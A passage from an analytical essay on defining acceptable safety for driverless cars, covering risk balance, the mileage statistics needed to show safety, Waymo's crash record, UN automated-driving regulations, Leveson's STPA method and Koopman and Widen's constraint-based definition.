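A positive risk balance doesn't guarantee the absence of unreasonable risk. Suppose a fleet causes half as many injuries as human drivers but sometimes stops on level crossings. A regulator could still find the stops an unreasonable risk because the company could easily prevent them. When NHTSA looks for safety defects, it similarly asks whether a specific behaviour or fault poses an unreasonable risk, and it hasn't historically weighed the fault against the vehicle's overall record. Zoox, for example, had to fix its lane crossings regardless of how well its cars drove otherwise.

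The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. An automated shuttle might be as safe as an ordinary car but replace a tram that was safer still. Its risk would be tolerable, since most people accept the risk of car travel every day, but the balance would be negative because replacing the tram would increase the overall risk.

### Equal averages, different risks

A risk balance usually compares expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. A 10⁻³ chance of one injury and a 10⁻⁶ chance of a thousand injuries both have an expected value of 0.001 injuries, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

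The difference matters for driverless cars because a whole fleet runs the same software. In one hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person this year, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, a shared software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing this year, and if it does, every car injures one person. The expected number of injuries this year is one for both fleets, but the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 100 million for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second.

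Past records are also much less informative about the second fleet. It has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without an injury, compared with about 1 in 22,000 for the first. A regulator who saw ten years without an injury could be fairly sure that the ordinary risk was low, but would have learned almost nothing about the shared fault.

The ISO definitions allow for this difference because they call risk a "combination" of probability and severity, not necessarily their product. Some regulators give large accidents extra weight. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites limits accidents that kill at least 10 people to one in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 to one in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer, although ten times rarer would keep the expected number of deaths the same.

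### How many miles show that a car is safe

Even ordinary risks are hard to measure if they are small. In their 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that human driving causes one death per million hours. They argued that a developer would therefore need about 30 million miles of driving, or a million hours at 30 miles per hour, to show that a car matched human drivers. They thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to show. The developer would have to start again after a change to the software that plans the car's movements.

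Those figures are too low for a confident claim. Suppose a car has driven n miles without a death, and p is its true probability of causing one per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To find the highest value of p that remains plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a death, its true death rate is at most 3/n per mile, with 95 per cent confidence. After 30 million miles without a death, the upper limit is one death per 10 million miles, three times the assumed human rate of one per 30 million. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same record. The car needs 90 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than a human driver, and 90 billion to show that it is a thousand times safer, which would take a fleet driving 5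 million miles a week about 350 years.

The assumed human rate is also higher than the actual US rate, which was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024. Showing that a system matches that rate would take 250 million miles without a death, or about 395 million with one death.

Developers can get an answer sooner by counting injuries, which are much more common than deaths. They must then assume that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. That is plausible if most crashes have similar causes, but a rare and violent kind of failure could make it false.

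### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most extensive published record. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives counts calculated from its published figures.

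| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93 |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86 |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. With three serious crashes observed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number extends to about 9, which would still be 85 per cent below the benchmark. The result has also been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, at 7.1 million miles, that found an 80 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries.

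The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the injury crash figures for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities.

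The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety considers only those the car causes. Front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by only 48 per cent and make up almost half of Waymo's total. In many of them, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. An independent study of earlier data found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

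That study, reported in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

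The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, based on few crashes, 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo's own study found 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods, and Teoh and colleagues used regional mileage data for human drivers. But the gap between the San Francisco figures shows how much a risk balance can depend on the baseline. Both studies still found large reductions overall, so it is hard to argue that Waymo produced the result through its choice of method.

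Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers on how often they are involved in deaths. At the 2024 American rate, ordinary driving over 271.3 million miles would lead to only about three deaths. Waymo therefore counts deaths and serious injuries together. It also points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulation, including its assumptions about what the other vehicle would have done.

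Waymo's record also combines many versions of the software, because dividing the miles would leave too few for each version. Miles driven on earlier versions still seem relevant to the current cars, because a new version keeps much of what made the old one safe, and a long series of good versions is some evidence about the company's methods. The view of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that every change cancels the earlier evidence therefore seems too strict. But the combined record can't rule out a serious new fault in the latest update.

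Before releasing a new version, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough by making a safety case for the absence of unreasonable risk. It uses the crash comparison afterward, as a check. The crash record establishes a positive risk balance for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. This is a narrower claim than saying the cars are acceptably safe.

Other companies' risk is harder to assess because they have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company that files reports, but it doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes, so a fleet with the same mix as human drivers could still crash ten times as often.

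### Which humans, and which miles?

Streetsblog's headline calls the human benchmark "way too low". The benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a machine can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all drivers shows their effect on the present situation, which is what matters for public health. In simulations, it also compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

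Autonomous cars can be held to a higher benchmark for the vehicle, if not for the driver. Waymo describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment than older ones. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, compared with 92 per cent fewer when the analysis included older vehicles, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

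The number of miles matters as well as the crash rate per mile, since robotaxis may lead people to travel more or to leave buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If Waymo's cars have 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, then 100 robotaxi miles cause the same number of injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. Those 100 miles reduce crashes only if they replace more than 18 miles of human driving. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. This is the wrong calculation, because robotaxis that mostly took people off trains could increase crashes without a large increase in the city's total mileage.

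### When the total falls but pedestrians die

A positive balance can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians. After driverless cars replace human drivers, 10 people a year die in cars and 40 die on foot. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have doubled. Koopman and Widen cite such risk transfer as one reason why a lower net risk than that of human drivers isn't enough for acceptable safety.

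Defenders of net risk can reply that banning the cars would lead to 50 more deaths a year. The people who would die in human-driven cars matter as much as pedestrians, even though nobody can name them in advance. Waymo cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled the choice between releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, releasing them earlier prevented more harm. This is a strong argument against waiting for perfect cars, but it is weaker if the company could protect pedestrians with a month's work, because the delay would lead to about four more deaths overall and the fix could save 20 pedestrians a year.

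They can also point out that most people both walk and ride in cars. If all residents of the city walked the same amount and rode the same amount, each person's yearly risk of death would fall from 100 to 50 in a million, and everyone would have reason to welcome the change. But suppose 200,000 residents never ride in cars, while everyone still walks the same amount. The yearly risk for those who ride falls from 120 to 52.5 in a million. Those who only walk remain safer than the riders, but their risk doubles from 20 to 40 in a million because of a service they don't use.

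A more promising reply is to require a positive balance for each group. Waymo's published figures already allow this check, and they show fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. So far, its cars haven't shifted the risk of injury onto people outside them, and the imaginary city is an argument about the definition rather than Waymo's record.

Applying the requirement to each group separately requires more evidence. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, showing that the cars kill no more of them takes five times as many miles as showing the same for all deaths. Dividing pedestrians further, by age or district, takes still more. Separate requirements also change the definition of safety, because they turn the limit on pedestrian deaths into a constraint.

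### Acceptable risk in law

Regulators have now adopted much of this language. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), the rules require manufacturers to show that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk, to run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life, and to monitor its performance on the road. The draft sent to the forum's members also required the driving system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

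That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, and crash rates can't easily measure it. Proposed guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, would let manufacturers choose how to show that they meet this standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, check that it behaves in specified ways, or combine several methods. No approach would count as better than another, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with quite different evidence.

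*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the January draft. The draft sets no numerical limit on risk, but it does contain some general requirements for driving, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity, which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety did not require.

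Read strictly, a rule against causing any collision would again require perfect compliance with that one specification, and no manufacturer could prove that its cameras will never cause a crash. The rule fits the rest of the draft better as an aim for the car's behaviour, with the safety case showing that the risk of missing that aim is low enough. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the regulations rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

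The rules the forum voted on in June exist in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One version belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities test and approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members of that version on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other version belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how much of that version to put into national law.

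The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to the people inside or to anyone else on the road. Because the rule names both groups, a regulator has grounds to object if a car protects its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, even if the car lowers total risk.

China is writing a more detailed national regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the UN draft and adds provisions to fit China's regulatory system.

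The US federal government had no comparable regulation of automated driving when Sidley published its analysis in March 2026. In January, NHTSA had used its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to ask the public whether the UN draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. The agency said the answers could inform future domestic rules on how automated systems drive. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text.

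One obstacle is that federal law requires American vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify for themselves that they comply. A safety case doesn't fit that system as well as a braking test with a fixed stopping distance does, because somebody has to judge whether the safety case's argument is convincing. American law applies the idea of unreasonable risk mainly after a car is on the road, when NHTSA decides whether a defect requires a recall.

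## Safety as meeting constraints set by those affected

Whether a risk is reasonable depends on who judges it. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, points out that somebody who profits from a machine and somebody it might injure may disagree about what is "reasonably practicable". Scientists can estimate a risk, but how much of it to accept is a question of values. Leveson therefore leaves acceptability out of the definition of safety, arguing that few people would call their bank account secure if it had only two break-ins a month. Leveson instead defines safety as freedom from losses that matter to a system's *stakeholders*, the people and organisations with an interest in it, and engineers measure how close the system comes to that ideal.

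Read strictly, this definition is as demanding as perfect compliance, and Leveson concedes that nothing is absolutely safe. In the same paper, she calls a system safe when no losses occur, but also says that engineers do not call systems "safe" or "unsafe". The definition is more useful as a starting point for design, where engineers begin with the losses people want to avoid and work back to the constraints that will prevent them.

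### Control from the legislature to the brakes

Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system because parts that work correctly can still combine to cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though its landing legs and software both performed correctly. The legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines.

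*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) explains accidents as failures to enforce constraints. A *controller* (a program, a person or an organisation) gives commands to whatever is below it and receives feedback. For a driverless car, the legislature passes laws, a regulator turns them into standards, the company turns those into policies and designs, and the software commands the brakes. The feedback passed back up includes accident reports, test results and sensor readings. An accident can happen because nobody was responsible for a constraint, because a command was wrong or ignored, or because the feedback was poor.

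In 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones, so the better equipment had removed a safeguard. Commanders could have restored it by ordering the pilots to use an older type of radio they also had.

### Working back from a blocked fire engine

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding the constraints. Suppose a city and a robotaxi company use it to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of fire engines.

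Analysts first list the losses, such as people dying in a fire or a building burning down. Then they identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. "The car obstructs an emergency vehicle" is a hazard, even though nobody is harmed if the fire engine is answering a false alarm. A failed siren detector is only one possible cause of that hazard. Analysts who started from failed parts could miss a car that blocks the road with every part working.

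Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the car must not obstruct an emergency vehicle. A second constraint is that if the car does obstruct one, somebody must notice and clear the way.

The analysts next draw the controllers and their commands and ask how each command could be unsafe. The table applies the method's four categories to the command "leave the traffic lane".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
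|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays in its lane as a fire engine comes up behind it |
| Given in the wrong situation | The car pulls in beside a hydrant that the crew needs |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts to move only after the fire engine has had to stop |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car stops with its rear still in the lane |

Each row leads to a more exact constraint. If the car can detect a fire engine 150 metres away, and the fire engine is travelling at 50 km/h, the fire engine will arrive 10.8 seconds after detection. A car that needs 6 seconds to clear the lane must start within 4.8 seconds. The company therefore can't rely on a remote operator who takes 30 seconds to respond.

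The last step is to find *loss scenarios*, which are ways things could go wrong. A controller may give an unsafe command because its *process model*, its picture of the situation, is wrong. For example, the software might detect the siren but place it in the next street. Or a controller may give the right command, but the command has no effect. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco that was blamed on a concert overloading the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. A remote operator's command to move would be useless in those conditions.

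Leveson prefers to eliminate a hazard. If that is impossible, engineers should try to make it rarer, then to keep it from causing a loss, and finally to limit the damage. Routing the whole fleet around a street with a fire would therefore be better than relying on each car to recognise a fire hose on the road.

In the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson says that STPA found more paths to accidents than older methods in every comparison, at lower cost. It may still miss some. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rate the method's cost as high and say it usually treats a neural network as a single controller and examines only its operation. They extended the analysis to data collection and training for a motorway driving system. In the fire engine example, their version could reveal that nobody had included sirens in the training data.

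### Goals and the limits on reaching them

Like Khlaaf, Leveson separates a system's goals from the limits on how it may reach them. A chemical plant that doubles both its daily ethylene output and its pollution meets its production requirement better but becomes less safe.

Safety is sometimes a goal as well as a constraint. Part of an air traffic controller's job is to keep aircraft apart, but controllers also try to land as many as possible. If every airline chose its own schedule, too many aircraft might arrive at Heathrow at 5 pm. Controllers have to improve the flow of aircraft without reducing the separation between them.

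Constraints can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of a hospital, where a treatment may harm a patient but withholding it may be just as dangerous. Similarly, a robotaxi waiting at a red light may have to enter the junction to let an ambulance behind it through. The *STPA Handbook* allows stakeholders to rank losses, so they could put a death above a traffic offence. Such a ranking resembles a rulebook, except that it ranks losses instead of rules.

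### Acceptable safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen turn the systems view into definitions for autonomous vehicles:

- A *loss* is any adverse outcome, including injury, damage to property or the environment, and negative effects on society. It counts no matter who is to blame.
- *Risk* combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders.
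- A *safety constraint* is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system.
- A *safety case* must show that safety engineering has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints.
- A system has *acceptable safety* if it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case.

Under this approach, a limit on total risk is one constraint among several. Others may protect particular groups or require the car to obey the law. Koopman and Widen describe the design task as constrained optimisation, in which designers trade one benefit against another only among designs that meet every constraint.

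In the city from the earlier example, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians. Suppose stakeholders require any driverless fleet that replaces these drivers to cause at most 100 deaths a year, including at most 20 pedestrians, and to obstruct at most 5 fire engines a year. Four designs are available.

| Design | All deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Fire engines obstructed | Average trip (minutes) |
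|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 60 | 17 |
| C | 65 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 18 | 2 | 16 |

A designer who minimises deaths chooses A, but the constraints rule out A because of the pedestrians and B because of the fire engines. That leaves C and D. C causes 15 more deaths a year than A. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce a system's overall benefit, possibly even its net safety.

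The definition also lets the company choose D over C, which saves passengers four minutes a trip but causes five more deaths a year. To prevent this, stakeholders would need another constraint, such as a duty to keep reducing deaths where the company reasonably can. Otherwise, a company that has met its constraints has no reason under this definition to make its cars safer.

### Blocked fire crews, a dragged pedestrian and rolling stops

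San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen say nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. A definition of safety based on crashes would exclude most of them. One based on risk could include the delays but might still allow them. Suppose one obstruction in 1,000 leads to a death. A stop that obstructs responders but avoids a 1 in 500 chance of killing a cyclist would then reduce the expected number of deaths.

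Koopman and Widen would instead require a car to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. They also suggest keeping other robotaxis off a street where one is stuck. These rules are easier to check than a calculation of how many deaths a delay might cause, and they don't force the company to choose between the cyclist and the fire crew.

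The people affected may object to a pattern even when each event is minor. Eleven of the 74 reports, or 15 per cent, came from the area around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. That figure alone doesn't prove that the robotaxis burdened the district unfairly, because the district also has an unusually large number of emergency calls. A constraint on such patterns would need to compare incidents with the number of calls or the miles driven there.

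In the 2023 dragging case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. A crash count would record one collision, which a human driver had started, but not the robotaxi's separate decision to move again. Under a definition based on risk, the additional injury would count, but the car could still qualify as safe if such events were rare enough. The company tried to present the incident as an unforeseeable freak event.

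A constraint could forbid a car that has hit somebody from moving until it knows where that person is. In Leveson's terms, the software gave an unsafe command because its process model was wrong. It told the car to pull over, as a car should when a fire engine approaches. An engineer who listed pulling over as safe in every situation would have missed the danger.

One maker had to recall a driving automation system for a safety defect because it was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). At that speed, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 1.8 metres, so the danger comes mainly from pedestrians it doesn't detect. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops prevent enough rear-end collisions to make the roads safer overall. A definition of safety based only on risk would then favour rolling stops, but Koopman and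 Widen think people would still see an unreasonable risk, because the maker had automated a violation of traffic law.

This is the least convincing of the three cases. If the imagined study were right, banning rolling stops would cause more harm than allowing them, and calling them illegal would be clearer than calling them unsafe. The law still gives the maker a good reason to have its cars stop, since other road users rely on cars to obey stop signs. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, it is likewise unacceptable for the car behind the delivery van to cross the solid line if stakeholders' constraints forbid it, but acceptable if they have adopted an exception like Idaho's and the car meets its other constraints.

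### Is this perfect compliance again?

"Meets all safety constraints" has the same logical form as "meets every specification", but the two definitions differ in what they cover.

| | Perfect compliance | Acceptable safety |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | Specifications written for the system | Requirements of stakeholders |
| What must comply | Every individual run | The system, including patterns across a fleet |
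| Conditions | Only those that the environment assumptions allow | Any that the system meets in the real world |

Koopman and Widen deliberately leave out the usual restriction to a given environment. If a sudden storm takes a car outside its operational design domain, the car must still respond in an acceptably safe way.

A constraint can also be a limit on probability. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips a week and may obstruct an emergency vehicle on at most one trip in 100,000. That allows an average of 10 obstructions a week, so a single obstruction doesn't make the fleet unacceptable. If obstructions are independent and the fleet is exactly at the limit, it will have 12 or more in about 30 per cent of weeks. It will have 25 or more in only about one week in 21,000, so that many would be strong evidence that the fleet is over the limit.

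Tolerances of this kind allow a realistic car to count as safe even though it sometimes makes an error. They don't help if stakeholders insist that a car must never hit a pedestrian, or set limits that no car can meet all at once. The list of constraints may also be incomplete. Koopman and Widen therefore include the whole life of the vehicle in their definition of safety engineering, so that its makers keep looking for missing constraints after it goes on sale.

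Leveson is more sceptical of limits on probability. In a column in Communications of the ACM, she writes that in nearly all of the hundreds of accidents she has studied, a risk assessment had ruled the accident out. In her slides, she cites the battery fires on Boeing's 787, which were estimated to happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Two happened in the first 50,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more fires in that time would have been about 1 in 80,000.

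Accident reports are a biased sample, however, because they leave out risk estimates that turned out to be right. Leveson's evidence shows that a low estimate can't establish safety by itself, but it doesn't show how often such estimates are wrong. A constraint on probability is still useful if the company compares the estimate with what happens on the road.

### Too many losses, and too many judges

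One objection to this definition is that almost anything can become a safety matter. The losses in the *STPA Handbook* include customer dissatisfaction and a failed mission, and one of its sample hazards is a satellite that can't collect scientific data. *E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to the ethics of AI systems and includes loss of fairness among the losses. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) uses STPA to look for psychological harm from automated vehicles. If lateness and discomfort also count as losses, "safe" comes to mean "satisfactory in every way".

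STPA also works for other properties, such as security and privacy, so a loss doesn't become a safety matter merely because the method can handle it. Kou and colleagues say that traffic violations and lost trust aren't safety-critical, but they include both in their analysis because a violation may lead to a serious accident and distrust may lead to misuse. Koopman and Widen go further and put legal and ethical constraints into the definition of safety itself. It would be clearer to label those constraints separately, so that a regulator could tell whether a car had failed because it endangered people or because it treated a district unfairly.

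Stakeholders also disagree. A fire department may want robotaxis to pull over at once, while cyclists want them never to stop in a cycle lane. On a street where the cycle lane is the only free space, no car can satisfy both. Leveson's definition reveals the dispute but contains no procedure for settling it.

Those affected may not be consulted. The *STPA Handbook* says management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. A pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi may be neither a manager nor a customer, and would have to rely on the government. Koopman and Widen's definition requires somebody to identify everyone who might be affected, but if the company does this, it can leave out the people most likely to object.

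The same problem affects the safety case. UL 4600 lets the company define "safe". Koopman and Widen instead tie the safety case to constraints from stakeholders and require its argument to be "sound", which in logic means that its reasoning is valid and its premises are true. This gives the company less freedom, but it still chooses the evidence and usually knows the system better than any reviewer.

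Pressure can weaken constraints even when everyone agrees on them. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, although some had backups. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers were in force, allowing NASA to fly with unresolved problems. Contractors also risked losing their main customer if they reported bad news. An outside regulator with access to the company's records could resist such pressure better than the people who wrote the safety case.

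### Hollnagel's alternative

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel defines safety as the capacity to succeed under varying conditions. He calls this view *Safety-II*, in which as many things as possible go right, to distinguish it from the conventional view, Safety-I, in which as few things as possible go wrong. In *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues credit Hollnagel with drawing attention to how hospital staff adapt their everyday work. Investigators usually study the one operation in a thousand that ends badly, but studying the other 999 may show how nurses and surgeons deal with missing equipment or late test results.

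Even work by its critics supports the idea. Dulac and colleagues report that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring prescribed procedures, and that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant contributed to the 1979 accident by following them. Rules written in advance can't cover everything, so a system needs some ability to cope without them.

Leveson objects that "things go right" is too vague to define safety. In the chemical plant, higher production counts as something going right, but it may increase pollution. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet could become more dangerous even as more things go right. Suppose the fleet completes 99 per cent of its trips and injures one person per million trips. The company then programs its cars to push through difficult traffic more often, so they complete 99.9 per cent of trips but injure three people per million.

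She also denies that conventional safety engineering merely reacts to accidents, and cites a US Navy programme called SUBSAFE. Before SUBSAFE began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. By 2020, it had lost no submarine in the programme. SUBSAFE concentrates on a single hazard, a submarine's inability to control flooding and recover from it. Other improvements to submarines may have helped, but the record is good evidence that engineers can prevent losses by concentrating on a hazard before it causes another accident.

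*Safety-III*, a white paper by Leveson (January 2026), extends the argument to healthcare. Leveson recommends tubes that physically can't connect to the wrong device, so that a patient's safety doesn't depend on a tired nurse noticing a mistake. Leveson also warns that a long run of success can make people overconfident. The paper's claim that purely reactive safety work has never existed is too strong, since Leveson's 2020 paper describes an earlier "fly-fix-fly" approach in which engineers investigated crashes and then fixed the causes.

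Leveson and Hollnagel agree more about how people should work than this dispute suggests. The 2026 paper says people usually vary their behaviour for very good reasons, and designers should make this variation safe. Leveson's main concern is that managers may rely on staff to compensate for a badly designed system.

A driverless car has no human driver to handle situations its rules don't cover. Koopman and Widen note that a human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead might take another route without needing a rule, but a robotaxi may drive straight into the congestion. Designers can make adaptability a constraint by requiring the car to get out of the way, or call for help in time, when it meets something it doesn't recognise. Testers could then place unfamiliar obstacles in its path and measure how often it leaves room for a fire engine.
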